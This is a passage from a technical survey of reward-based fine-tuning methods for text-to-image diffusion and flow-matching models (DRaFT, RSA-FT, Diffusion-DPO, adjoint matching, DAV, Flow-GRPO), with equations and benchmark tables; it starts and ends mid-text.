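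Guo and colleagues trained with each method for six hours on two GPUs. One reward was left-right symmetry, which depends on the whole layout. The asymmetry score fell from 0.853 for the base model to 0.418 with DRaFT-LV and 0.138 with ShortFT. The two methods were much closer on HPSv2, where DRaFT-LV scored 33.1 and ShortFT 33.9 (multiplied here by 100). These results suggest that backpropagating through one late step is nearly enough to improve general appeal, but not composition.

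Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeapAlign*, send the gradient to early steps without a second model. Their method generates an image normally, picks two random points along the way, and sends the gradient through two long leaps, one from the first point to the second and one from there to the finished image. Memory use stays constant however many steps the sampler takes. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, point out that a long leap can end at a different image from the one the sampler produced, which makes the gradient unreliable. They instead replay the sampler's own steps and send the gradient through only a few of them.

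*Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026) generates images with the sampler but sends no gradient back through it. The method uses the reward gradient at the finished image to build training targets for noisy copies of that image. Clark and colleagues had tried reusing one image's gradient for its noisy copies in DRaFT-LV and found training unstable. The newer method works on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but it is an approximation because the correct direction at a noisy image can differ from the one at the finished image.

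### Images that fool the scorer

A precise gradient also makes it easier for training to exploit the scorer's weaknesses. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this deliberately with an image classifier. The prompts named a bear, a dog or a mouse, and the reward was high when the classifier labelled the result "cat". The tuned model mostly kept the animals' shapes but gave them cat-like textures. Classifiers of this kind were already known to rely on texture more than shape, and the gradient alone was enough to steer the model towards that bias.

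Such exploits can happen unintentionally. When Clark and colleagues trained on the aesthetic score, the images improved at first, but every method eventually produced nearly identical high-scoring pictures. Randomly disabling up to 95% of the scorer's units during training didn't prevent this. Rewarding differences between images preserved some variety but lowered the aesthetic score. Tuning on preference models had a milder side effect, sometimes making the image generator draw elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for simple ones.

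Some of the gain was also specific to the scorer. Training DRaFT-1 on PickScore raised its HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.288, less than a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2 itself. Clark and colleagues compared three ways to limit overfitting: a KL penalty, early stopping, and multiplying the trained LoRA weights by a number below 1, which moves the model part of the way back to the base. Scaling the weights worked best, and it needs no retraining.

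### Optimising the worst score nearby

Kim and Sim tried to make the reward itself harder to exploit. If an image is good, its score should survive a tiny change to the pixels, whereas a score that depends on a fragile pattern may drop sharply. They define the sharpness of the reward as the average fall from an image's score to the worst score within a small distance ρ:

S = E[ r(x) − min r(x + δ) ], with ‖δ‖ < ρ

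For small ρ, the reward falls most when x moves directly against the gradient, so the fall is approximately ρ‖∇r(x)‖. One gradient calculation is enough to estimate it.

When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on HPSv2 with DRaFT-K, sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward. Both scores stood in for human preference, as no people rated the images. The measurements also come from successive points in training, so some other change during training may have moved sharpness and the two scores in opposite directions.

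RSA-FT trains the model to raise the lowest reward near the current image and weights, instead of the reward at that exact point. It shifts the image and the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, then computes the update from the shifted versions. This needs no change to the reward model, but each update requires a second gradient calculation.

The largest improvement came with AlignProp on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Ordinary training on HPSv2 raised the score on its later version, HPSv2.1, from 23.6 to 24.9 but lowered PickScore from 20.6 to 20.2, a sign of reward hacking. With RSA-FT, the two scores reached 32.0 and 21.5. The HPSv2.1 score rose so much that RSA-FT probably also improved the optimisation itself. On the larger model FLUX.1-dev, the gains over ReFL were small. HPSv2.1 rose from 30.2 to 30.3, and PickScore rounded to 22.6 with both methods. Kim and Sim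 also ran a study with 17 human raters, who preferred the RSA-FT images, but they describe it as too small for definitive conclusions.

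## Diffusion-DPO: learning from preferred and rejected images without a reward model

Developers can also train without a reward model, rather than making one harder to exploit as RSA-FT does. Wallace, Dang and colleagues introduced one such method, Diffusion-DPO, in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) had introduced for language models a few months earlier. Training is offline, so the model does not have to generate images as it trains.

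### From votes to denoising errors

The derivation starts from the reward-weighted distribution, p*(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) e^(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, c) = β log[ p*(x | c) / p_ref(x | c) ] + β log Z(c)

Anyone who knew the optimal model could therefore work out the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. In the earlier example with three images and β = 1, C's probability rose from 0.20 to 0.53 and A's fell from 0.50 to 0.18. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.97 for C and −1.03 for A. They differ by 2, the gap between the two rewards.

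DPO puts the model in training, p_θ, in the place of the unknown p* and inserts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the Z terms cancel:

L_DPO = −E log σ( β log[ p_θ(x_w | c) / p_ref(x_w | c) ] − β log[ p_θ(x_l | c) / p_ref(x_l | c) ] )

A language model can evaluate this easily, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. As *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) notes, the same ratio is intractable for a diffusion model. Wallace and colleagues got around the problem in three steps, with t again counting the sampler's steps:

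1. They assign the reward to the whole denoising path x_T, …, x_0 and, as in DPOK, apply the KL penalty to paths instead of finished images. The loss keeps its form, but it now contains the log-ratio of path probabilities, averaged over the paths that could have produced each image. This log-ratio is a sum over steps.
2. They move the averages outside the loss. The function −log σ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its value at an average is at most the average of its values. Training can therefore minimise an upper bound that needs only one randomly chosen step per pair, multiplied by T to stand for the whole sum.
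3. They replace the unknown path with ordinary noising. The dataset contains finished images but not the paths that led to them, so the program adds noise to each image as in pretraining. Each step is a Gaussian, and its log-ratio becomes a difference between two squared errors.

For an image x with noisy version x_t, define the change in denoising error relative to the reference model as

d(x) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(x_t, t, c)‖²

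A negative d(x) means that the tuned model predicts the noise in this image better than the reference model does. The final loss is

L = −E log σ( −βTω_t [ d(x_w) − d(x_l) ] )

where ω_t is a positive weight that depends on the noise level. For a flow-matching model, the error in the predicted velocity replaces the error in the predicted noise. The third step is an approximation, so the final loss is no longer a strict upper bound on the one the derivation started from.

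Diffusion-DPO needs four network passes per training example, two through the model being trained and two through the frozen reference model. DDPO needs 50 passes just to generate one image.

### Training on Pick-a-Pic

The training data came from Pick-a-Pic, which Kirstain and colleagues collected through a web application where thousands of users entered prompts and compared the resulting images. Liu and colleagues caution that the users of one application may not represent the wider public. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* that the second version of Pick-a-Pic has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts, excluding ties. The images came from a beta version of SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

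Wallace and colleagues tuned SDXL on these pairs, and human raters preferred the tuned model to the original. Li, Xu and colleagues later scored the released Diffusion-DPO models on Pick-a-Pic test prompts, alongside models trained with supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset. PickScore is multiplied by 100 here.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.5: PickScore | Stable Diffusion 1.5: ImageReward | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: ImageReward |
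|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.7 | −0.15 | 22.0 | 0.51 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.2 | 0.50 | 22.2 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.1 | 0.08 | 22.6 | 0.76 |

Diffusion-DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning on SDXL but much worse on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The source of the images is a likely reason. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can improve just by imitating images from stronger models. SDXL has little to gain from imitating its own beta version, so the votes matter more for SDXL. PickScore also overstates the quality of every method in the table to some extent, because its developers trained it on Pick-a-Pic votes.

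Developers soon used the method in models they released. Liu and colleagues report that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied it to their large base models and used the tuned models when distilling a faster version.

### A loss that measures only the gap

The loss depends on the difference between two changes in error, and says nothing about either change alone. Suppose the multiplier βTω_t is 100, and compare two tuned models on the same pair:

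| | Change in error on the preferred image | Change in error on the rejected image | Difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Model A | −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.05 | 0.007 |
| Model B | +0.02 | +0.07 | −0.05 | 0.007 |

Model A has improved on the preferred image. Model B has become worse on both images, but it has the same loss as model A because it has worsened more on the rejected one. The loss also does almost nothing to correct model B, because the update's strength is proportional to 1 − σ(5), or about 0.7%, compared with 50% before training.

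Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion-SDPO* that real training can behave like model B. When they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO, the error rose on both the preferred and the rejected images while the gap between the two errors widened. HPSv2 and PickScore improved at first, then levelled off or fell, and the images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts.

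The two images share one set of weights, so an update that damages the model's handling of the rejected image can also damage its handling of the preferred one. Diffusion-SDPO limits this by scaling down the rejected image's part of the gradient. Let L_w and L_l be the error terms for the preferred and rejected images, and let λ be the weight on the rejected one. After a small update of size η,

change in L_w ≈ −η( ‖∇L_w‖² − λ ∇L_w · ∇L_l )

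If the dot product is zero or negative, pushing away from the rejected image does no harm to the preferred one. If it is positive, L_w stays level or falls only when

λ ≤ ‖∇L_w‖² / (∇L_w · ∇L_l)

Computing this limit from the gradients of all the weights made training about 72% slower. Fu and colleagues therefore use g_w and g_l, the gradients with respect to the network's outputs, which are available at almost no cost:

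λ = (1 − μ) ‖g_w‖² / (g_w · g_l), kept between 0 and 1

The constant μ is a safety margin for the approximation. The experiments use μ = 0.9 for Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and μ = 0.6 on SDXL. At μ = 0.9, the rejected image keeps only about a tenth of its influence when the two output gradients are nearly identical.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguard raised ImageReward from 0.17 to 0.62. Supervised fine-tuning scored 0.66, and both methods had a PickScore of 21.7, so the safeguard mainly recovered what supervised fine-tuning could achieve alone. On SDXL, ImageReward was 1.03 with the safeguard, 1.02 with ordinary Diffusion-DPO and 0.85 with supervised fine-tuning. The rejected images were therefore useful on SDXL, but the safeguard added little.

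Fu and colleagues also tried a fixed λ, which gave roughly two thirds of the improvement in PickScore and HPSv2 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from weakening the push away from rejected images rather than from calculating the exact limit. All these results are automatic scores, and the guarantee holds only for small updates.

### Single ratings instead of pairs

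Diffusion-DPO assumes that every judgement compares two images for one prompt. Many websites instead collect likes and dislikes of single images. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, introduced Diffusion-KTO to use such ratings. It maximises

E σ( w [ β log( p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) / p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t) ) − Q_ref ] )

with w = 1 for a liked image and w = −1 for a disliked one. Q_ref estimates how far the model has moved from the reference model on unrelated examples, so a liked image has to gain more than this general drift. The idea comes from prospect theory, an account of human decisions in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

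The sigmoid is flat at both ends, so there is little to gain from pushing a disliked image further and further away. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues tested this on two-dimensional toy data. When they used a utility function shaped like the Diffusion-DPO loss, the model's samples moved so far from the undesirable region that they also missed the desirable one. Samples stayed closer to the desirable region with the sigmoid. This agrees with what Fu and colleagues saw in images.

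Raters preferred Diffusion-KTO's images to those of the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, in 75% of comparisons and to Diffusion-DPO's in 69%. If these votes followed the Bradley-Terry model, Diffusion-DPO would beat the base model only about 57% of the time. This estimate is rough because the whole study had 300 responses, but it is consistent with the weak automatic scores on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

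Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues inferred likes and dislikes from comparisons in Pick-a-Pic. They counted the 237,530 images that had won at least one comparison as liked and the 690,538 that had not as disliked, so a good image could count as disliked because it lost to a better one. They also drew liked images 80% of the time, which brings the method closer to supervised fine-tuning and may explain part of its advantage on this base model.

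### Preferences that change from step to step

Diffusion-DPO applies one preference label to every noise level. If a person prefers an image for its composition even though its hands are worse, the loss favours that image at the late steps that form the hands as well as at the early steps that set the layout. Step-aware preference optimisation instead assigns preferences to individual denoising steps. According to Liu and colleagues, this more detailed feedback has improved alignment but requires more computation and a more complex algorithm.

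Those labels are hard to get because people cannot easily compare two images that are still mostly noise, and ImageReward is also unreliable at early steps. A step-aware method needs a reliable way to judge images at those steps, which brings back some of the reliance on a learned scorer that DPO was meant to remove.

### Fresh pairs from the current model

*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a similar method, D3PO, at about the same time as Diffusion-DPO. The current model generates several images from the same starting noise, and a person compares them. The model then trains on the noisy intermediate images produced during generation, rather than on images from a fixed dataset with noise added artificially.

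D3PO treats denoising as a decision process, as DDPO does, and applies the DPO loss to one step at a time. Yang and colleagues estimated that training on a whole denoising path at once would need more than 100 GB of GPU memory. To use every step, they assume that if a person prefers the final image, each step that led to it was also better, an assumption that step-aware methods reject.

In one test, a program chose the "preferred" image by file size or aesthetic score. D3PO saw only which image had won, yet it came close to methods that used the actual scores, including DDPO. In another, people judged how well images matched their prompts, with 4,000 prompts and two images per prompt in each of ten rounds. Raters then compared four models on 300 new prompts:

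| Model | Share of human preferences |
|---|---|
| D3PO | 55.7% |
| Reward-weighted training | 18.7% |
| Base model | 14.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on preferred images | 11.0% |

The result is strong, but one training run required about 40,000 human comparisons. In the experiments with human feedback, the tuned model from each round became the reference model for the next, so the penalty limited how far the model moved in each round but not its total distance from the base model.

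### A different direction of fit

Li, Xu and colleagues show that, with many samples from the reference model, Diffusion-DPO minimises the KL divergence from the optimal, reward-weighted distribution to the trained one. This heavily penalises a model for missing anything the optimal distribution contains, so a model that cannot fit everything spreads its probability across all of it. Their method, divergence minimisation preference optimisation (DMPO), minimises the divergence in the opposite direction. It penalises the model mostly for generating images that are rare in the optimal distribution, which favours the most common kind of preferred image.

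If u is the quantity inside σ in the Diffusion-DPO loss, the DMPO loss for a pair is

σ(u) log[ σ(u)/(1 − α) ] + σ(−u) log[ σ(−u)/α ]

This loss reaches its minimum at u = log[(1 − α)/α], whereas the Diffusion-DPO loss keeps falling as u grows. With α = 0.01, the minimum is at about u = 4.6, and widening the gap further raises the loss.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Li, Xu and colleagues report that DMPO achieves a PickScore of 21.7 and an ImageReward of 0.54 on the Pick-a-Pic prompts, well above Diffusion-DPO. Human raters also preferred DMPO to the other methods. In a toy experiment, however, the good data formed two clusters in a 6:4 ratio, and DMPO concentrated on the larger one. If the clusters were two styles that appealed to different people, the model would favour the more common style at the expense of those who preferred the other.

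DMPO also depends only on the gap between the two images. When Fu and colleagues reimplemented it, the error on preferred images drifted upwards, as it did with Diffusion-DPO. Their version had an ImageReward score of 0.32 on the HPSv2 prompts, compared with the 0.64 that Li, Xu and colleagues report. Adding the safeguard raised the score to 0.71. The two groups used very different learning rates, so the original gain may depend on the settings.

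### Cheap training on old images

Developers can reuse one set of votes for any number of offline runs, but the votes concern images from other models. If a current model would never make the mistakes in a rejected image, pushing it away from that image teaches it little. If the preferred image is worse than the model's usual output, training on it may make the model worse. Liu and colleagues note that most public preference datasets consist of images from versions of Stable Diffusion, and that using them on a different model can cause significant misalignment.

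A reward model can suffer from the same mismatch, but it can score new outputs. Lamba and colleagues point out that it can also generalise to new prompts and be reused over several rounds of training. DPO avoids errors in a separate reward model, but it provides no training signal for images that nobody has voted on.

Old preference pairs can still help newer models. Li, Xu and colleagues applied DPO to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model, and its ImageReward score on Pick-a-Pic prompts rose from 0.98 to 1.22 and its PickScore from 22.2 to 22.8. But both measures reflect votes on older images, so they may miss flaws that matter more in newer ones.

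Some later methods try to get more out of existing data. *Arena as Offline Reward* (2026) estimates the quality gap between the images in each pair and uses it as a finer reward, so a narrow win can count for less than a clear one. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) compares highly ranked images with samples from the current model, so the dataset does not need rejected images. These samples reflect the model's current mistakes, but generating them adds computation to training again.

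## Adjoint matching: reaching the reward-weighted distribution without losing variety

In theory, maximising reward minus a KL penalty on finished images gives the reward-weighted distribution, which favours high-reward images but keeps some of everything the base model could make. Methods such as DPOK instead apply the penalty to whole denoising paths. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues showed in *Adjoint Matching* (2024) that this usually leads to a different distribution, and they proposed a training method that corrects it.

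### A penalty that depends on the starting noise

Let t run from 0 to 1 again, so that x_1 is the starting noise and x_0 the finished image. A penalty on denoising paths compares the tuned model with the reference model from the same starting noise, which neither model can choose. The tuned model can therefore only reweight the images that each x_1 can lead to:

p*(x_0 | x_1) = p_ref(x_0 | x_1) e^(r(x_0)/β) / Z(x_1)

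The normalising constant Z(x_1) depends on the starting noise, so a starting noise that leads only to poor images still produces its full share of the output.

In the earlier example, images A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. Suppose half of all starting noises lead only to A, and the other half lead to B 60% of the time and to C 40% of the time.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
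| Reward-weighted distribution | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Optimum with a penalty on paths | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The worst image keeps half of the probability. With an ODE sampler the bias is total, because each starting noise leads to exactly one image and so has no alternatives to reweight.

### A sampler that forgets where it started

The problem disappears if the finished image is independent of the starting noise, because Z is then the same for every x_1. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues get this independence by training with an SDE sampler whose noise follows a particular schedule, which they call memoryless. On the straight noising line it is

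g(t)² = 2t/(1 − t)

The noise is infinitely strong at t = 1 and fades to zero as the image becomes clean. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (Beyler and Bach, 2026) explains why this works. With this schedule, the sampler exactly reverses a random process that gradually turns images into noise. That process leaves nothing of the original image, so the image and the noise are independent whether the process runs forward or in reverse.

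DDPM, the standard random sampler of older diffusion models, follows the memoryless schedule when its steps are small. Flow-matching models usually run with an ODE sampler, so developers have to switch samplers for training but can switch back afterwards. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that only the memoryless schedule allows this switch back. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) points out that training with any other schedule ties the tuned model to that schedule.

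### Turning the reward gradient into a regression target

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues treat fine-tuning as stochastic optimal control, the theory of steering a randomly moving system at the lowest cost. The tuned model adds a push g(t)u(x_t, t) to the reference sampler's movement, and training maximises

E[ r(x_0) ] − (β/2) E[ ∫ ‖u(x_t, t)‖² dt ]

The KL divergence between the tuned and reference paths from the same starting noise is half the expected value of the integral of ‖u‖² over time. With the memoryless schedule, u = (2/g)(v_ref − v_θ), so the same change in velocity adds 81 times as much to the integral at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9.

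The best push at a noisy image depends on how a small change to that image would affect the final reward, less the control costs still to come. The gradient that measures this, calculated backwards along one path, is called the adjoint. Some of its terms describe how the change would alter the push itself. These terms average to zero once the model is optimal, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues drop them. What remains is the lean adjoint:

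a_0 = ∇r(x_0)/β

a_{t+Δ} = a_t − Δ · ( ∂/∂x [ 2v_ref(x_t, t) + x_t/(1 − t) ] )ᵀ a_t

DRaFT carries the reward gradient backwards in much the same way, but through the model in training. Here it passes through the frozen reference model and serves only to set a target for the velocity at each step:

L(θ) = Σ_t (4/g(t)²) ‖ v_θ(x_t, t) − [ v_ref(x_t, t) − ½ g(t)² a_t ] ‖²

The program treats the paths and targets as constants, so each step becomes a separate regression problem, as in pretraining. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that the optimal push is the only stationary point of this loss. Beyler and Bach note that such a guarantee applies to an unrestricted function, whereas a network with finitely many weights can have other stationary points. They also note that it doesn't ensure that gradient descent will converge.

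The training also departs from the theory in several ways. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues used 40 steps and capped the noise at t = 1, where the formula gives infinity. They also raised the noise slightly near the clean end, which made learning substantially faster. Each update used only 20 of the 40 steps, always including the last ten. Large loss terms were clipped, which removes their gradient. This clipping affected about three quarters of the terms from the first ten steps.

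### More variety than DRaFT, but less reward

The experiments used a flow-matching base model that generates 512-pixel images. The reward was ImageReward multiplied by a constant λ, which serves as 1/β. All methods trained for roughly the same time on two GPUs. The scores below are averages over three runs, each tested on 1,000 new prompts with the ODE sampler. The base model's guidance scale was 1.0, which ordinarily means no guidance. ClipScore measures agreement with the prompt, and DreamSim diversity measures how different the images for one prompt look. HPSv2 is multiplied by 100.

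| Method | Updates | Hours | ImageReward | ClipScore | HPSv2 | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | −0.92 | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DRaFT-1 | 4,000 | 39 | 1.25 | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 | 1,500 | 41 | 0.42 | 30.1 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| ReFL | 6,000 | 48 | 0.71 | 30.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DPO | 1,000 | 33 | −0.96 | 27.8 | 17.3 | 54.1 |
| Adjoint matching, λ = 1,000 | 1,000 | 43 | 0.45 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
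| Adjoint matching, λ = 12,500 | 1,000 | 43 | 0.78 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

DRaFT-1 raised the training reward far more than adjoint matching did, but it did no better on the other measures. The two methods tied on HPSv2 within the margin of error, and adjoint matching followed prompts slightly better. DRaFT-1 lost about half of the base model's variety, while adjoint matching lost about a third with λ = 12,500 and a quarter with λ = 1,000. DRaFT-40, which sends the gradient through the whole path, kept nearly as much variety as adjoint matching with λ = 12,500 but followed prompts less well.

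The DPO result is weak evidence against Diffusion-DPO, because Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trained the DPO model on pairs of imperfect images sampled from the model during training, with preferences from ImageReward, instead of on people's choices among better images.

Adding guidance after fine-tuning improved prompt agreement and, to some extent, preference scores, but reduced variety. With ten sampling steps, adjoint matching lost its advantage over DRaFT-1 on every measure except variety, while with 100 or 200 steps the advantage grew.

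Probably none of these models reached the reward-weighted distribution. With λ = 12,500, a difference of 0.01 in ImageReward multiplies an image's relative probability by e^125, or more than 10^54. A model that matched this target would produce almost only the top-scoring images for each prompt, yet the tuned model's average score was only 0.78. Much of the variety in the table therefore probably remains because training stopped before the model reached the target. In practice, λ sets how strongly training pushes the model toward higher reward, and a developer still has to choose when to stop.

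### When the exact target is unbalanced

Beyler and Bach question whether the reward-weighted distribution is the right goal. Their simplest example has two equally common clusters of points, one tighter than the other, and a reward for lying close to a line through both centres. Flattening each cluster towards the line could increase its reward. But the tight cluster starts out closer to the line, so the exact reward-weighted distribution also gives that cluster more probability, raising its share from 50% to as much as 59%, however far apart the clusters are.

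The effect was much larger on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the reward was for brightness. A zero usually has more white pixels than a one. Adjoint matching raised the average brightness to 0.176, but zeros then made up 18.0% of the output and ones only 3.4%. The model could have brightened every digit instead of drawing more zeros.

Sampling determines which digit appears before it determines the details, so Beyler and Bach multiply the control cost by a weight that is high early in sampling and low later, which requires no extra computation. With the weight high for the first 45% of the path, brightness reached 0.180, with 10.5% zeros and 9.1% ones. They have not yet tested the method on text-to-image models, where the prompt already determines some of the content that the digit class represents in this experiment.

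### Dropping the noise for speed

In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) deliberately give up the exact reward-weighted distribution. They train with the ODE sampler, which avoids the very large noise at the start, and penalise the size of the change in velocity. The gradient passes backwards only through v_ref, and the target becomes v_ref − λa_t.

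They also used truncation, which limits the backward calculation and the loss to the last few steps, and a higher-power penalty, which evens out the changes between steps. A gradient eight times as long calls for a change eight times as large with the usual squared penalty, but only twice as large with a fourth-power penalty.

The table below shows results from tuning FLUX.2-Klein, a model with 4 billion parameters, for 500 updates on HPSv2. LPIPS measures how much images for the same prompt differ, and coverage measures how much of the base model's range the tuned model retains.

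| Method | Seconds per update | HPSv2 | ImageReward | LPIPS | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.290 | 1.07 | 0.505 | – |
| DRaFT-1 | 25 | 0.458 | 1.56 | 0.401 | 0.08 |
| ReFL | 24 | 0.466 | 1.47 | 0.431 | 0.05 |
| Last step, squared penalty | 32 | 0.413 | 1.47 | 0.448 | 0.38 |
| Last three steps, fourth power | 65 | 0.449 | 1.56 | 0.432 | 0.22 |
| All 20 steps, squared penalty | 345 | 0.382 | 1.16 | 0.449 | 0.26 |

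The version with three steps and a fourth-power penalty nearly matched DRaFT-1 on both rewards and had almost three times its coverage, but each update took more than twice as long. Calculating the whole path took over ten times as long as calculating one step and gave lower rewards.

Most of the speed came from truncation. On SiT-XL/2, a smaller model, an update using the last ten steps took about 47 seconds with either sampler, and the rewards were similar. Beyler and Bach also point out that truncation doesn't stop the early steps from changing, as happened with DRaFT-1.

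### Reinforce Adjoint Matching

All these versions need the reward's gradient, so the reward can't be a rule or an object detector's yes-or-no output. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for this gradient, the noisy sampling and the backward calculation.

They start from a property of the optimal process. Fine-tuning changes which clean images are likely, but the noisy versions of any given image have the same distribution as in pretraining. The program can therefore generate an image with any sampler, score it, and add noise to it directly. To avoid differentiating the reward, Bergmeister and colleagues use the same identity as REINFORCE, which needs only the reward's value. For a generated image x_0 and fresh noise ε, the velocity target is

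v_target = v_ref(x_t, t) + r(x_0) [ (ε − x_0) − v_θ(x_t, t) ]

The term in brackets is the error that the pretraining loss would measure on this image. The model moves towards the image if the reward is positive and away from it if the reward is negative, while v_ref anchors the target to the reference model. In the experiments, r is the image's advantage within a group of 24 images for the same prompt. The program noises each image eight times, so one generation yields eight training examples.

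The formula leaves out the gradient of the future control cost, because every way of estimating it was too noisy or required too much computation for large image models. The method therefore no longer targets the reward-weighted distribution exactly. Its result matches the exact optimum when the reward is weak, but can differ from it when the reward is strong.

Bergmeister and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards separately. GenEval rose from 0.64 to 0.97 in 270 updates, and the model matched Flow-GRPO's best score of 0.95 in about a fiftieth as many updates, with similar compute per update. ImageReward on unrelated prompts also rose, from 0.82 to 1.19. Training for legible text raised accuracy from 0.56 to 0.97 in 60 updates, but ImageReward fell to 0.44. Flow-GRPO reached a lower text accuracy, 0.92, but kept ImageReward at 0.95. The main comparison includes five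 measures of image quality but none of variety, so it doesn't show whether the new method preserves variety, which is adjoint matching's chief advantage.

### Search first, then imitate

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, took a different route to variety without requiring a reward gradient. Their method, DAV, alternates between searching for good images and training the model to imitate them. With t counting the sampler's steps, the search aims to draw each step from

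η(x_{t−1} | x_t) ∝ p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) e^(Q(x_t, x_{t−1})/α)

Here Q estimates the eventual reward by predicting the finished image from x_{t−1} and scoring the prediction, with a discount at early steps, where predictions are poor. The program generates several candidates for x_{t−1} and selects among them with probabilities that favour high Q. Using the reward's gradient to generate better candidates is optional.

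Training then raises the model's probability of taking the steps that the search found. This minimises the KL divergence from the search results to the model. Minimising it in this direction favours covering every kind of image the search found, whereas DDPO's updates can concentrate on one kind of high-scoring image.

However, the target changes each round because each search starts from the latest model. With exact searches and fits, no discounting and a memoryless sampler, k rounds would multiply the base probabilities by e^(kr/α), so variety would keep shrinking. The DAV-KL variant counters this with a penalty for moving away from the base model.

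Lee and colleagues tested both on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 40 animal prompts and the aesthetic score as the reward. They stopped DDPO and DRaFT just before those methods over-optimised.

| Method | Aesthetic score | LPIPS variety | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |

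DAV reached the highest reward of the four and kept more variety than DDPO or DRaFT. The aesthetic score is differentiable, though, so this comparison doesn't test rewards that lack a gradient. Lee and colleagues also applied DAV to image file size and to DNA sequences, where it gave a better balance between predicted activity and diversity than DDPO did.

The search appears to be essential. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with ordinary samples weighted by their exponentiated reward, much as in reward-weighted regression, the aesthetic score did not rise. The search is also the most computationally demanding part of the method, because it has to generate and score many candidates along each path before the model can learn from that path.

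## Flow-GRPO: comparing groups of images from flow-matching models

Bergmeister and colleagues compared Reinforce Adjoint Matching with Flow-GRPO, the method that made policy gradients practical for flow-matching models. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined DDPO's treatment of denoising as a decision process with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from language-model training that compares each output with others for the same prompt. By early 2026, more than 200 papers had followed in this line of work, according to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026).

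### Adding noise without changing the distribution

Flow-matching models normally use an ODE sampler, which is deterministic, so a policy gradient has no alternative steps to compare and no useful step probabilities. Two images for one prompt differ only because of their starting noise, which the model doesn't control. One could compute an image's probability from how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around it, but this takes a lot of computation for a large network.

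Liu and colleagues therefore replace the ODE with an SDE that has the same distribution of noisy images at every time t. Noise of strength σ_t would spread the images out on its own, adding ½σ_t²∇²p_t to the rate at which their density p_t changes. An extra drift of ½σ_t²∇log p_t towards likelier images adds −½σ_t²∇·(p_t∇log p_t). Since p_t∇log p_t is simply ∇p_t, the two terms cancel, and the density changes exactly as it did under the ODE. On the straight noising line, the network's velocity supplies ∇log p_t, and one step of the new sampler is

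x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δ [ v_θ + (σ_t²/2t)(x_t + (1 − t)v_θ) ] + σ_t √Δ · ε, with σ_t = a √( t/(1 − t) )

The constant a sets the noise level. Each step is now a Gaussian with spread σ_t√Δ, and its mean μ_θ is everything before the last term. The KL divergence from the reference model's step is again a scaled squared distance between two means, which simplifies to

KL = (Δ/2)(1/a + a/2)² · ((1 − t)/t) · ‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

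This schedule has the same shape as the memoryless one from adjoint matching, which has a = √2. Liu and colleagues use a = 0.7, which gives about a quarter of the memoryless schedule's noise variance, so adjoint matching's guarantee that users can switch back to an ODE sampler does not apply. Sheng and colleagues experimented with DDPO and MixGRPO, a later variant of Flow-GRPO, and found that the difference in reward between the stochastic and ODE samplers narrowed as training went on.

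### Scoring an image against its group

For each prompt, the model generates a group of G images. The advantage of image i is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

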